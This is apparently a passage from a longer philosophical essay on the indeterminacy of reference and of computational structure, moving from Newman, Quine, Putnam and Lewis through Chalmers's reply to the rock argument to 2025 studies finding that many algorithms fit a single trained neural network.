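Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know the structure of the parts of the physical world that nobody perceives, but nothing about their qualities. For instance, the physical causes of high and low notes must form a series that matches the series of notes, but we cannot know what those causes are like. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compared this structural knowledge to what someone could tell a blind man about a picture.

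By structure Newman meant what isomorphic collections share. For example, a drawing with a dot for each person in a group and a line between each pair of acquaintances has the same structure as the group. If structure is all we know, then we know only that *some* relation links the parts of the world in a certain pattern. Newman showed that this is almost no knowledge at all. His argument amounts to this:

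1. Draw any pattern of dots and lines, with n dots.
2. Take any collection of n things and pair each dot with a different one of them, in any way at all.
3. Define a relation S that holds between two of the things exactly when a line joins their dots.
4. Because of how we defined S, the pairing preserves the pattern in both directions. The collection therefore has the structure we drew.

Suppose we draw three dots in a row, like the rooms in the robot's flat, and draw lines joining the first to the second and the second to the third. We pair the first dot with a teaspoon, the second with a bell and the third with the Moon. The relation S then holds between the teaspoon and the bell and between the bell and the Moon, in either order, and between nothing else. Under S, the three objects have the same structure as the flat.

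They also have every other structure that three things can have. Three things form nine ordered pairs, counting each thing paired with itself, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible relations among them. These relations fall into 104 different patterns, and any three things have all 104. If we learn that a collection has one of these patterns under some relation, we learn only that it has three members. *Is Structure Not Enough* points out that the number of things is the only part of the knowledge Russell describes that we would still need observation to discover.

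S may seem illegitimate because we defined it by listing the pairs it holds between. Newman considered the reply that such relations are "fictitious" and only "real" ones count, and he answered that real relations are also easy to find. Suppose we name four events a, α, β and γ, and we want a relation that links a to each of the others and links nothing else. The relation "their names come from different alphabets" does this, and it is not just a list.

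A defender of Russell could then insist that the relation must be an important one. But if we know nothing about relations except which things they link, we cannot compare their importance. Newman concluded that Russell had to allow direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as being next to each other in space and time. That raised the question of why we could not also know other qualities directly. Russell conceded in a letter that his claim to know only structure was either false or trivial.

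The proof holds, but only against theories that set no limit on which relations count. The robot's builders set a limit when they decide that D stands for sharing a door. Shea's conditions also set one, because distance helps explain how a rat reaches its food and the alphabets we use to name places do not. Structure alone could not rank relations this way, so Shea's ranking must come from the causes of the rat's success.

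### Quine's rabbits

Quine began with a language that no outsider has translated. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who sees a rabbit run past and hears a local speaker say "Gavagai". The linguist tries the word on other occasions and finds that speakers agree when there is a rabbit in view and disagree when there isn't. As a one-word sentence, "Gavagai" evidently means something like "There's a rabbit." As a *term*, however, it could apply to several kinds of thing:

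- whole rabbits
- undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear that is still on its rabbit
- brief stages in the life of a rabbit

Whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts and a stage of it, and anyone who points at the rabbit also points at a part and a stage. The linguist could point first at an ear and then at a foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" would suggest that the word applies to whole rabbits. But to ask the question, the linguist must already have translated a local phrase as "the same as", and that phrase might instead mean "belongs with". Quine called this problem the *inscrutability of reference*.

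Gareth Evans replied in 1975 that words also have to combine with other words. Suppose speakers see a brown rabbit with a white tail and reject "white gavagai". If "gavagai" applied to undetached rabbit parts, the tail would be a white gavagai and they should accept the phrase. Someone could keep the parts interpretation by having "white" apply instead to any part of a mostly white animal, but then other words may need similar reinterpretation.

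Quine described a way to reinterpret every name and predicate at once so that the changes cancel out. A *proxy function* assigns each object another object as its proxy, and no two objects share a proxy. Each name then designates the proxy of the thing it used to designate, and each predicate applies to the proxies of the things it used to apply to. In Quine's example, each object's proxy is the rest of the universe. "Tabitha" now designates everything except the cat Tabitha, and "is a cat" applies to anything that is the whole universe minus one cat. "Tabitha is a cat" is true exactly when it was true before, the same sights and sounds prompt speakers to say it, and every inference works as it did. Quine saw no reason to adopt such a scheme, but he held that no evidence could rule it out.

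This argument combines two claims, which Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, finds in both Quine and the philosopher Donald Davidson. The first is that the use of language, described purely as observable behaviour, is compatible with countless different schemes of reference. The second is that only such behaviour determines reference. Proxy functions establish the first claim but cannot establish the second.

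Causal theorists will deny the second claim. When a speaker sees Tabitha, the light reaching the speaker's eyes has bounced off the cat, not off the proxy, which is the whole universe minus the cat. This rules out the proxy, but it doesn't rule out the rabbit parts in Quine's original example, because light that bounces off a rabbit also bounces off part of one. That example is therefore harder for a causal theory than Quine's general recipe for proxies, even though the recipe produces much stranger readings.

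### Putnam's permutation argument

Putnam gave a general proof in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). A *permutation* π rearranges the things in a domain: it sends each thing to something in the same domain, and exactly one thing goes to each place. Given any interpretation of a language, we can use π to build another:

- If a name designated x, it now designates π(x).
- If a predicate applied to x, it now applies to π(x). If a relation held between x and y, it now holds between π(x) and π(y). Nothing else satisfies either of them.

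A simple sentence keeps its truth value because π has been applied both to what its names refer to and to what its predicate is true of. Sentences built with "not", "and" or "or" keep theirs because their truth values depend only on those of their parts. Sentences with "every" or "some" also keep theirs because π reaches every object in the domain. If everything satisfied an expression before, everything satisfies it now. By building up from simple sentences in this way, we can show that no sentence in the language changes its truth value.

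In the robot's flat, we can send the kitchen to the hall, the hall to the bedroom and the bedroom to the kitchen:

| Symbol | Builders' reading | Permuted reading |
|---|---|---|
| g1 | kitchen | hall |
| g2 | hall | bedroom |
| g3 | bedroom | kitchen |
| D holds between | kitchen and hall; hall and bedroom | hall and bedroom; bedroom and kitchen |

All four stored sentences are true on both readings. When we shuffled the names earlier, two sentences became false because D still meant that a door joins two rooms. Here the meaning of D changes along with the names, so D holds between the bedroom and the kitchen, which have no door between them, but not between the kitchen and the hall, which do.

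It might seem that we could expose the permuted reading by changing the flat. If someone bricks up the door between the kitchen and the hall, "D(g1, g2)" becomes false on the builders' reading. If D were just a fixed list of pairs, the sentence would stay true on the permuted reading. Putnam avoided this difficulty by letting the reinterpretation vary with the circumstances. His example was "A cat is on a mat":

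| Possible world | "Cat" applies to | "Mat" applies to | "A cat is on a mat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true |
| A cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false |

In the last case the sentence is false because no cherry is on a quark. The actual world belongs in the first row, so on this reading our word "cat" refers to cherries. Yet the sentence is true in the same possible worlds as on the ordinary reading. Putnam proved that we can reinterpret a whole language in this way. So knowing the truth value of every sentence in every possible world is not enough to work out what the words refer to.

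Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, point out that milder versions of this are common. "Kim is taller than Sally" and "Sally is shorter than Kim" are true in the same situations, although the corresponding words differ. They add that the argument does not count against linguists who use Tarski's methods, which take the reference of words for granted.

The argument does create a problem for McDermott's account of the robot that jumps out of the way of cars. He excluded the rice-pudding reading by requiring that what the sensors write into memory usually be true. A permuted reading meets this requirement just as well, because it gives every stored sentence the same truth value as the standard reading in every situation. The robot's inferences are also just as reliable under the permuted reading. The variants McDermott set aside as unimportant therefore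 include readings on which the robot's symbol for cars refers to cherries.

### Causation as more theory

Putnam (1977) had already considered the obvious reply that cats cause us to say "cat" and cherries don't. In *Realism and Reason*, he imagined an ideal theory that agrees with every observation and is as simple and elegant as anyone could wish. Many philosophers think such a theory could still be false. But if the theory is consistent, it has a model, and if the world contains enough things, we can carry the model's relations across to them, as Newman did. The theory is then true of the world on that interpretation. To call it false, we have to deny that this interpretation is the intended one, and Putnam asked what could make any other interpretation the intended one.

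According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, this argument means that people who believe in a world independent of our theories must hold either that a theory could pass every conceivable test and still be false, or that ordinary words such as "cat" are massively indeterminate. Putnam thought both options absurd. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, remarked that Newman had anticipated the argument and that it does not need the advanced theorems of logic Putnam used to present it.

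Putnam's reply to the causal theory was that the reference of "causes" is as puzzling as the reference of "cat". Suppose a permutation π swaps each cat with a cherry and leaves everyone's utterances alone. On the permuted reading, "causes" holds between a cherry and an utterance whenever the corresponding cat caused that utterance. The sentence "Cats cause us to say 'cat'" therefore remains true, even though its first word now refers to cherries. Putnam held that a causal theory of reference just adds more sentences to reinterpret, an argument known as the "just more theory" reply.

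Lewis, following Michael Devitt, answered that Putnam had misunderstood the proposal. The causal theorist requires that words refer to things that really stand in the causal relation to them, not that the *sentence* about causes come out true. Cherries don't stand in that relation to our uses of "cat", so the permuted reading is wrong, however we reinterpret the word "causes".

Lewis saw that an opponent can ask how the words "causal relation" got their meaning, and ask again after every answer, so the causal theorist can never win the debate. But the theorist's account may still be correct, and the causal relation may have given the theorist's words their meaning. Lewis also thought that people find Putnam's reply persuasive because they assume that we decide how our words refer. If we did, every constraint on reference would be something we say or think, so it would indeed be more theory.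 Lewis concluded that we do not decide how our words refer.

Lewis's point is easier to see with a robot, because the robot need not have any symbol for causation or reference. When its tap detector responds to a tap, the robot stores T(g1). We can use a permuted reading that applies T to the bedroom instead, but that does not change what sets off the detector. If causal relations determine reference, they do so without any statement of the causal theory in the robot's memory.

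Putnam asked what makes one of the countless relations between words and things the relation of reference. He argued that we cannot single it out with the word "causes", which is another sign whose own reference would need fixing, and he thought the alternative was a mysterious direct grasp of the relation. When Devitt insisted that causation itself fixes reference, Putnam objected that this treats nature as if it had chosen an interpretation for us, which he considered magical. Lewis asked why a direct grasp would help at all. He could not see why intuiting a cat with a sixth sense should tie a word to her better than seeing her does.

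Lewis and Devitt are right on the narrow issue, because reinterpreting a statement about a causal relation does not change the relation. But Putnam can fairly ask which causal relation determines reference. Cats cause us to say "cat", but so do the light they reflect, the images on our retinas and the people who taught us the word. A causal theory has to explain why the word refers to cats rather than to these other causes. Theories based on function are attempts to explain this, and Putnam's argument does not show that they must fail.

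PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains that Putnam wanted to discredit the picture of language that led to the conclusion that "cat" might refer to cherries. He did not believe the conclusion himself. He proposed instead that understanding a word consists in knowing how to use it and how to check statements that contain it. On that view, "'Cow' refers to cows" is trivially true and needs no further relation to support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* records that he later gave up the argument altogether.

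### Natural properties

Lewis agreed with Putnam that something besides the truth of our beliefs must limit reference. But he didn't think it had to be causation, because a causal link often works as part of a description, such as "the kind of tree that causes our talk of beeches". He preferred a constraint on the candidates for reference, which he adapted from G. H. Merrill and had also discussed in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). Some collections are more natural than others, in that their members belong together rather than being a miscellaneous assortment. The more natural a collection is, the more *eligible* it is to be what a word refers to.

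Lewis ranked silver things above metal things, metal things above green things, and green things above "grue" things. Nelson Goodman invented the category "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Lewis's example of a poor candidate was the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe.

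The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Lewis measured how natural any other property is by how long a definition we would need to define it in terms of these. The definition of a cat would be very long, but the definition of Putnam's alternative would be even longer, because it would have to include definitions of cats, mats, cherries, trees and quarks, as well as the rules for switching among them. The right interpretation best balances the naturalness of the referents with the truth of what we say, so a word such as "grue" can still refer to an unnatural category if nothing else fits how people use it.

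On this view, a consistent theory is no longer guaranteed to be true, because the interpretations that would make it true may use ineligible referents. But Lewis admitted that in Quine's example, rabbit parts and rabbit stages seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. He accepted some indeterminacy of this kind.

Putnam called Lewis's natural classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". In *Putnam's Paradox* (1997), Bas van Fraassen calls the position "anti-nominalism" because it holds that classes are real and that some are natural and others arbitrary. Lewis replied that physicists claim to discover natural properties, so anyone who takes physics at face value already accepts them.

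Robert Williams raised a more technical difficulty in 2007. Every consistent theory has a model made of numbers, and a definition of fixed length can specify it. If defining cats in terms of fundamental physics is complicated enough, the numerical reading counts as more natural, and our whole theory is about arithmetic. Naturalness therefore may not exclude the numerical reading of the robot's sentences without help from causal links.

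On Lewis's theory, a machine and a person might both refer to silver even if they learned to recognise it in very different ways, because natural properties are natural for everyone. But many of our concepts depend on human interests. In his Gifford lecture *The Project of Artificial Intelligence*, Putnam pointed out that knives do not all look alike, but people make them all for cutting or stabbing. A machine that groups them as we do must therefore be able to attribute purposes to people. A machine might also know exactly what white is on a colour chart without seeing why people call pinkish-grey human beings "white". Lewis's theory gives little reason to expect machines to share such concepts.

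Machines can also use similarities that people cannot see. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs so that a neural network misclassified them, then labelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog to any person. A new network trained only on these pictures classified unaltered photographs correctly far more often than chance. The changes therefore contained patterns that correlate with cats in ordinary photographs.

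If a network relies on such patterns, its internal state for "cat" might stand for cats or for the patterns. Cats are the more natural candidate, but the patterns fit the network's responses more closely. Lewis left the balance between fit and naturalness vague, so his theory may not settle which one the state stands for.

### The best overall interpretation

Davidson, Daniel Dennett and Williams hold that a system's states have whatever meanings the best account of its behaviour as a whole assigns them, a view called *interpretationism*. Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows only which sentences a speaker accepts in which circumstances. The interpreter looks for Tarski-style rules that give truth conditions for all the sentences and, following the *principle of charity*, prefers rules that make the speaker mostly right and consistent. If someone says a certain sentence whenever it rains,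 the interpreter therefore takes it to be about rain rather than snow.

The principle of charity doesn't exclude permuted readings, because they make the speaker right exactly as often as the ordinary reading does. Davidson accepted this and thought it harmless. He compared different schemes of reference to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which use different numbers to record the same temperatures. For him, reference was a tool for working out the truth conditions of sentences. That may be enough for someone who wants to understand what a speaker says, but it is less helpful to an engineer who wants to find the one state in a robot's memory that stands for the kitchen and change it.

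Dennett's version is the *intentional stance*. We predict what a system will do by assuming that it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation and acts rationally on them. If this regularly produces good predictions that we could not easily get another way, the system really has those beliefs and desires. Dennett allowed that two interpretations might do equally well, but he expected this to be rare. To illustrate, he composed a small crossword with two complete solutions and observed how hard it would be to make a large one. However, the comparison does not apply to Putnam's permutations, because they change the meanings of all the words together, while both solutions of a crossword have to consist of ordinary English words with their usual meanings.

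Williams's *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020) takes more account of how a system connects to the world. The functions of perception and action first determine what some states are about, much as in the theories of Neander and Shea. The best interpretation of the remaining beliefs and desires is then the one that makes the system most *reasonable*, which requires more than consistency. A person who has seen many green emeralds reasonably expects the next one to be green. If we interpreted this person as thinking about grue, we would be attributing to them the unreasonable expectation that emeralds first examined after the chosen date will be blue. Interpreting people as thinking about natural properties usually makes them look more reasonable, which explains why naturalness matters without adding it as a separate rule.

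An interpretationist can discover concepts that people lack. Suppose the cleaning robot stores D for rooms joined by an open archway but not for rooms joined by a door too narrow for it to fit through. The robot makes many mistakes if D means "these rooms share a door", but it is almost always right if D means "there is an opening that this robot can drive through". An interpretationist who applies the principle of charity will therefore prefer the second interpretation, though we might never think of it if we only tried translations into familiar words.

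The view is harder to apply to a machine that reasons in an unfamiliar way. In the Gifford Lectures, Putnam uses an example from Goodman. As far as Putnam knew, no one who had entered Emerson Hall at Harvard could speak Inuit. A machine might generalise from this and predict that an Inuit speaker who walks in will lose the language. People find the prediction silly even if they have never counted the cases for and against it. We could interpret the machine as reasoning badly about Inuit or as reasoning well about something else. Williams's account would favour the interpretation on which it reasons well, but the standard of good reasoning is ours, and a machine that generalises so differently may not share it.

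Sloman's objection to judging machines by their behaviour alone also applies here. If one robot finds its way around a flat with a map and another makes the same movements by looking them up in a table, an interpreter who only watches them has no reason to attribute different beliefs to them. But only the first robot has a state that stands for the kitchen and helps it plan routes, and the interpreter would have to open the robot up to find that state.

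## Whether a machine has one definite internal structure

To find the state that stands for the kitchen, we would have to work out which internal states the robot has and how they lead to one another. Every view that gives structure a role in meaning assumes that this is possible. But the voltages in a computer chip change constantly, and somebody has to decide which differences in voltage count as different states. Putnam and Searle argued that we are so free in this decision that almost any object has almost any computational structure. If they are right, a machine's structure puts almost no limit on what its symbols could be about, because the machine has almost every other structure as well.

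### The rock and the wall

Putnam's version appeared in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). It concerns *finite automata*, abstract machines with a fixed number of states and rules that determine which state comes next. His example has two states, A and B, and simply alternates between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains how Putnam would find this automaton in a rock between 12:00 and 12:07:

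1. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice.
2. Divide the period into seven minutes. Let s₁ be the range of physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the range for the second, and so on.
3. Define a physical state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and another, b, as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
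4. Let a stand for A and b for B.

| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The recipe works for any automaton that receives no input. If the cleaning robot goes through 500 internal states, we can pair them with 500 successive states of the rock. When the robot repeats a state, we join the matching rock states with "or". Newman used the same trick when he defined a relation by listing the pairs it holds between.

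Searle made a similar claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) and repeated it in a 1992 book. He held that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in its molecules' movements has the same form as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

### Chalmers's reply

David Chalmers, a philosopher who defends computational theories of mind, answered that the rock matches only one *run* of the automaton. He argued that a real implementation must also be disposed to go from state a to state b whenever it is in a, however it got there. If a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that Putnam's mapping does not include. Most automata also have states they do not enter on a given run, and Putnam's construction gives these no physical counterpart.

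However, Chalmers found that an object needs only a clock and a dial to meet this requirement. The clock reliably passes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we pair the clock's states with one run of the automaton. If that run leaves out some of the automaton's states, we start a second run from one of them and pair it with the clock's states when the dial is at 2, and so on. Every transition is then reliable, including those that never happen. Chalmers concluded that an automaton without inputs has too little structure to describe a mind.

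Adding inputs does not fully settle which internal structure a machine has. One machine might output zero whatever number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. Chalmers showed that the first machine, if given a dial and a record of all its past inputs, meets the conditions for implementing the second.

His solution was to require separate parts. In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, the overall state is a list of components, each with several possible values, and the rules determine how each component's next value depends on the current ones. In a physical implementation, each component must occupy its own region, and every combination of values must lead to the transition the rules specify. Suppose the robot stores its position, its battery level and the state of the hall door in three places. If we changed only the entry for the door,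 the robot's next position would have to change as the program requires. The rock has no parts that we could vary like this.

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012; written in 1993, with this part published in 1994) estimates how demanding the requirement is. An automaton with 1,000 components and ten values for each has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and each state constrains what must happen next. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states satisfies all these constraints at less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰)^(10¹⁰⁰⁰). The calculation treats transitions as random, which is not how physical objects behave, but the burden of proof is now on anyone who claims that a wall runs the word processor WordStar.

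Chalmers's account still allows a false implementation if every component keeps a complete record of every other component's past. With three components, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long, and no real object could hold them. Chalmers thought such a system still lacked the right kind of causal structure, but he could not state the missing condition exactly. His demand that components occupy separate regions may also be too strict. Many ordinary computers move stored items as space becomes free, so no item has a fixed region. But if we drop the demand and define each component by an arbitrary pattern across the whole system, the extra structure disappears and false implementations become easy to construct again.

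Others object to the appeal to what a system *would* have done. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's question of whether blocking a connection that a system is not using at the moment could really change what it is experiencing. Bishop also rejects this part of Chalmers's reply in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. The objection is strongest for conscious experience at a single moment, but weaker for the robot's map, because something hardly counts as a map if it could not have guided the robot along any other route.

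Searle had already allowed that a tighter definition of computation might rule out the conclusion that every object performs every computation. He thought the deeper problem was that physics contains no symbols, so an observer has to assign them. Chalmers accepts a weak form of this claim, because he thinks one object usually implements several computations and we choose which of them to talk about. But he holds that whether the object implements a particular computation is an objective matter.

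### One circuit, two functions

The circuit that we can read as either "and" or "or" shows how much choice Chalmers's conditions leave. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate of this kind. Its two inputs and its output each carry either a low voltage, between 0.2 and 0.7 volts, or a high one, between 1.0 and 1.5 volts. The output is high only when both inputs are high. On one reading high voltage is 1 and low is 0, and on the other it is the reverse:

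| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If 1 means "true", the third column is the truth table for AND and the fourth is the truth table for OR. Both readings describe the same voltages, wires and reliable transitions, including those that other inputs would have produced. Both readings therefore satisfy Chalmers's conditions.

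Logicians call AND and OR *duals* because exchanging 1 and 0 throughout turns one into the other. A few functions, such as NOT, are their own duals, meaning that the exchange leaves them unchanged. The same is true of any circuit built entirely from such functions. As Fresco and colleagues point out, these functions become rarer as the number of inputs grows. With two inputs, 4 of the 16 possible functions are their own duals, but with five inputs only one in 65,536 is. Engineers do not choose functions at random, though. The standard circuit for adding three binary digits has two outputs, and both are their own duals, so the circuit still adds when 1 and 0 are exchanged.

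The ambiguity also affects quantities that vary smoothly. A device that adds its inputs can serve as a multiplier if we take the inputs and the output to be logarithms, which is how a slide rule works. Fresco and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a neuron that helps locusts escape from approaching objects. Its cell body could be adding two quantities or multiplying two others by adding their logarithms. They argue that to choose between these descriptions, a scientist has to look beyond the cell body, for example at the neighbouring structures that supply its inputs.

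In all these cases we agree about which physical states the device has and disagree about what they stand for. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, separate this from disagreement about the states themselves. Their example is a gate with three voltage ranges:

- If exactly one input is between 7 and 10 volts, so is the output.
- If both inputs are between 0 and 3 volts, so is the output.
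- In every other case the output is between 4 and 6 volts.

Suppose we count the top range as 1 and the other two as 0. The gate then outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, which is XOR ("exclusive or"). If we group the middle range with the top one instead, the gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, which is OR. XOR and OR are not duals, so relabelling cannot turn one into the other, and the two descriptions differ in structure as well as interpretation.

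### What separates true from false

Sloman reached the same symmetry in 1985 by asking what makes one of a machine's symbols mean "true". Storing a statement doesn't settle this, because a machine can also store false statements. Reasoning doesn't settle it either. A program in the language Prolog answers questions by deriving statements from others in its memory, and a completed derivation can be read as showing that a statement is true or that it is false. The rules that preserve truth on the usual reading preserve falsehood on the swapped one, and the program takes the same steps on both.

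A swap can be partial or full. Suppose the robot marks T(g1) with 1 after its detector responds to the tap in the kitchen. In a partial swap, T still applies to rooms with a tap but 1 means "false", so the robot has stored that the kitchen has no tap. In a full swap, T also changes and applies to rooms *without* a tap. The robot has then stored that it is false that the kitchen lacks a tap, which means that the kitchen has one. The same holds for compound sentences, since "p and q" is true exactly when "not p or not q" is false. A full swap therefore doesn't change the information about the flat in the robot's memory, so only the partial swap needs an answer.

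Sloman's first suggestion was that truth is associated with the capacity to survive thorough checking. When the robot returns to the kitchen, the detector responds again and T(g1) keeps its 1. But the robot may also have marked T(g2) with 0, and this entry survives a visit to the hall, where there is no tap. Surviving a check therefore suggests that a sentence and its mark are correct as a pair. We can infer that 1 means "true" only if the detector has already tied T to rooms with a tap. Sloman added that checks can go wrong, as when dust covers the detector.

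He also suggested storing only the sentences that the machine accepts, so that a sentence's presence in memory shows that it is taken as true and no separate marks are needed. This convention alone doesn't settle whether the stored sentences are accepted, because a memory could equally well hold a list of rejected sentences, as a shop might keep a list of cancelled credit cards. Which kind of list it is depends on what the machine does when it finds a sentence there.

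Sloman thought the deepest difference lies in the link between beliefs and desires, because true beliefs generally allow a planner to get what it wants. Suppose the robot needs water, looks for a room it has marked with T and 1, drives to the kitchen and fills its tank. Only the usual reading makes the robot both sensible and successful. On the partial swap, it goes for water to a room it believes has no tap, yet finds water there every time. If we swap the desire as well, so that the robot wants an empty tank, its choice of room makes sense, but it always fails because it comes back with a full tank.

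This is the most convincing of the three proposals, and it also explains what makes a memory a list of accepted sentences. It holds only for the most part because, as Sloman noted, a true belief can lead to a disastrous plan when a machine combines it with a false one or reasons badly, and satisfying one desire may frustrate a more important one. The proposal also requires a machine with desires, or at least goals of its own. A single gate has none, so Sloman's answer doesn't determine whether the gate by itself is an AND gate or an OR gate.

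### Whether content identifies the computation

Some philosophers conclude that we cannot say what a circuit computes until we know what its states represent. Mark Sprevak defended this view in 2010, partly with the AND/OR example. He also considered two machines that perform the same calculation, one with electrical signals and the other with marbles. Their inputs have nothing physical in common, so he held that the calculations are the same because the signals and the marbles represent the same things.

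Dewhurst, in *Rejecting the Received View*, replies that the gate computes neither AND nor OR until somebody labels its voltages. It computes whatever the table of voltages describes. He compares the gate with the soft-drink machine, whose users determine which coin its internal state represents. If two machines process signals identically but people use one to play chess and the other to predict the stock market, Dewhurst holds that they perform the same computation. Sprevak can agree that they do in one sense, but he thinks that in another sense they do not, and that only content explains both senses.

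A later version of Dewhurst's view identifies a computation by its physical properties. Fresco and colleagues object that, on this version, an electrical AND gate and one that runs on water compute different functions, as do two electrical gates that use different voltage ranges. Much of the reason for describing machines as computers is that very different hardware can do the same thing, and this version gives that up.

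Papayannopoulos and colleagues set out several positions between these two. Oron Shagrir separates *implementing* from *computing*. A gate implements every structure that fits it but typically computes only one function, and content determines which. Gualtiero Piccinini looks instead at how a system interacts with its immediate surroundings. Fresco and colleagues accept the ambiguity and suggest that brains may benefit from it, since one group of neurons could serve several tasks.

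If one system implements two automata, each complex enough for a mind, Chalmers expects there to be two minds, as there might be in a computer running two advanced AI programs at once. Shagrir thinks such cases undermine the idea that having a mind is just a matter of implementing the right computation.

Shagrir's and Sprevak's position is a problem for anyone who wants structure to help determine meaning, because if we need to know a state's content before we can say which structure the machine has, we cannot use the structure to discover the content. This circularity is easy to avoid for the AND/OR gate. The pattern of high and low voltages is the same whether we read the gate as AND or as OR, so the structure is definite and only its interpretation is open, as with any other symmetry.

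The gate with three voltage ranges is harder because its structure depends on how we group the ranges, but the rest of the machine can help determine the grouping. If the next component switches at 3.5 volts, it responds to the middle range as it does to the top one and uses the gate as OR. If it switches at 6.5 volts, it uses the gate as XOR. We can discover this with a voltmeter, without knowing what any voltage represents. Grouping the ranges this way also fits the requirement that a system exploit a correspondence. If the machine contains both kinds of component, it uses both structures, and we have no reason to insist on one.

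### Many explanations of one trained network

Engineers choose which voltages count as states in a computer chip, but nobody makes that choice for a trained network. Researchers who want to know which algorithm a network has learned therefore have to identify its states and its algorithm together. Two studies from 2025 examined whether only one combination of states and algorithm fits a given network.

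In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could try every possible explanation of certain kinds. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps. For instance, a network could compute "a or b" and "a and b", then combine them, or check separately for "a without b" and "b without a".

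One search began with *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. The researchers found 85 perfect circuits, then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate that fitted its activity. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, 45,543 in all. The AND/OR ambiguity does not account for this number, because they had already excluded readings that differed only by exchanging 0 and 1.

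In the other search, Méloux and colleagues started with an algorithm and looked for its steps inside the network. To test a match, researchers run the network on one input, copy part of its internal state into a run on another input, and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for each, in 159 places altogether.

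They repeated the searches on networks with hidden layers of two to five units. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the other. The search that began with circuits never found just one explanation for a network. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding more than four gates did not reduce it significantly further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

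These totals overstate how many different explanations a network has, because the researchers count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in slightly different sets of units. Also, a circuit that still works after the rest of the network is removed can do the task alone, but the whole network may not rely on it. The copying test avoids this second problem because it leaves the network intact, and two different algorithms still passed it.

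Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about the copying test. Information in a network is often spread over many units, so researchers first apply a mathematical map that re-expresses a layer's activations as a new set of variables. They then copy those variables from one run to another. The theorem places no limit on how complicated the map may be, and it has five assumptions:

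- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish any two inputs.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, *every* algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly. Roughly, each input produces a distinct pattern in each layer, so a map built with full knowledge of the network can identify the input from its pattern and arrange the patterns to produce whatever the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

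Their experiments show that people often can. They used language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". They looked for an algorithm that records the order in which the names appear and then uses that order to choose one. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm matched the models perfectly on test sentences even before training, when their weights were random. It also matched fully trained models that had never learned the task, though less accurately. In a small network for a different task, the most complex map reached over 80 percent accuracy before training. An algorithm that only copies part of the input stayed at about 50 percent with every map. Further tests suggested that this was because the non-linear map was not powerful enough.

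An untrained network has not learned to keep track of names, so the structure must come from the map. The copying test meets Chalmers's condition that an implementation must hold for more than a single run, because it covers what the network would do in other circumstances. But it does not meet his condition that variables occupy separate regions, since each new variable can depend on a whole layer in an arbitrary way. Chalmers had warned that dropping this condition would allow trivial implementations again. We cannot simply restore it, because a trained network may spread one piece of information over many units.

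A common compromise is to allow only *linear* maps, which build each new variable as a weighted sum of activations. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their success rose with the model's progress on the task. We would expect this of a test that detects something the model has learned. But there is good evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

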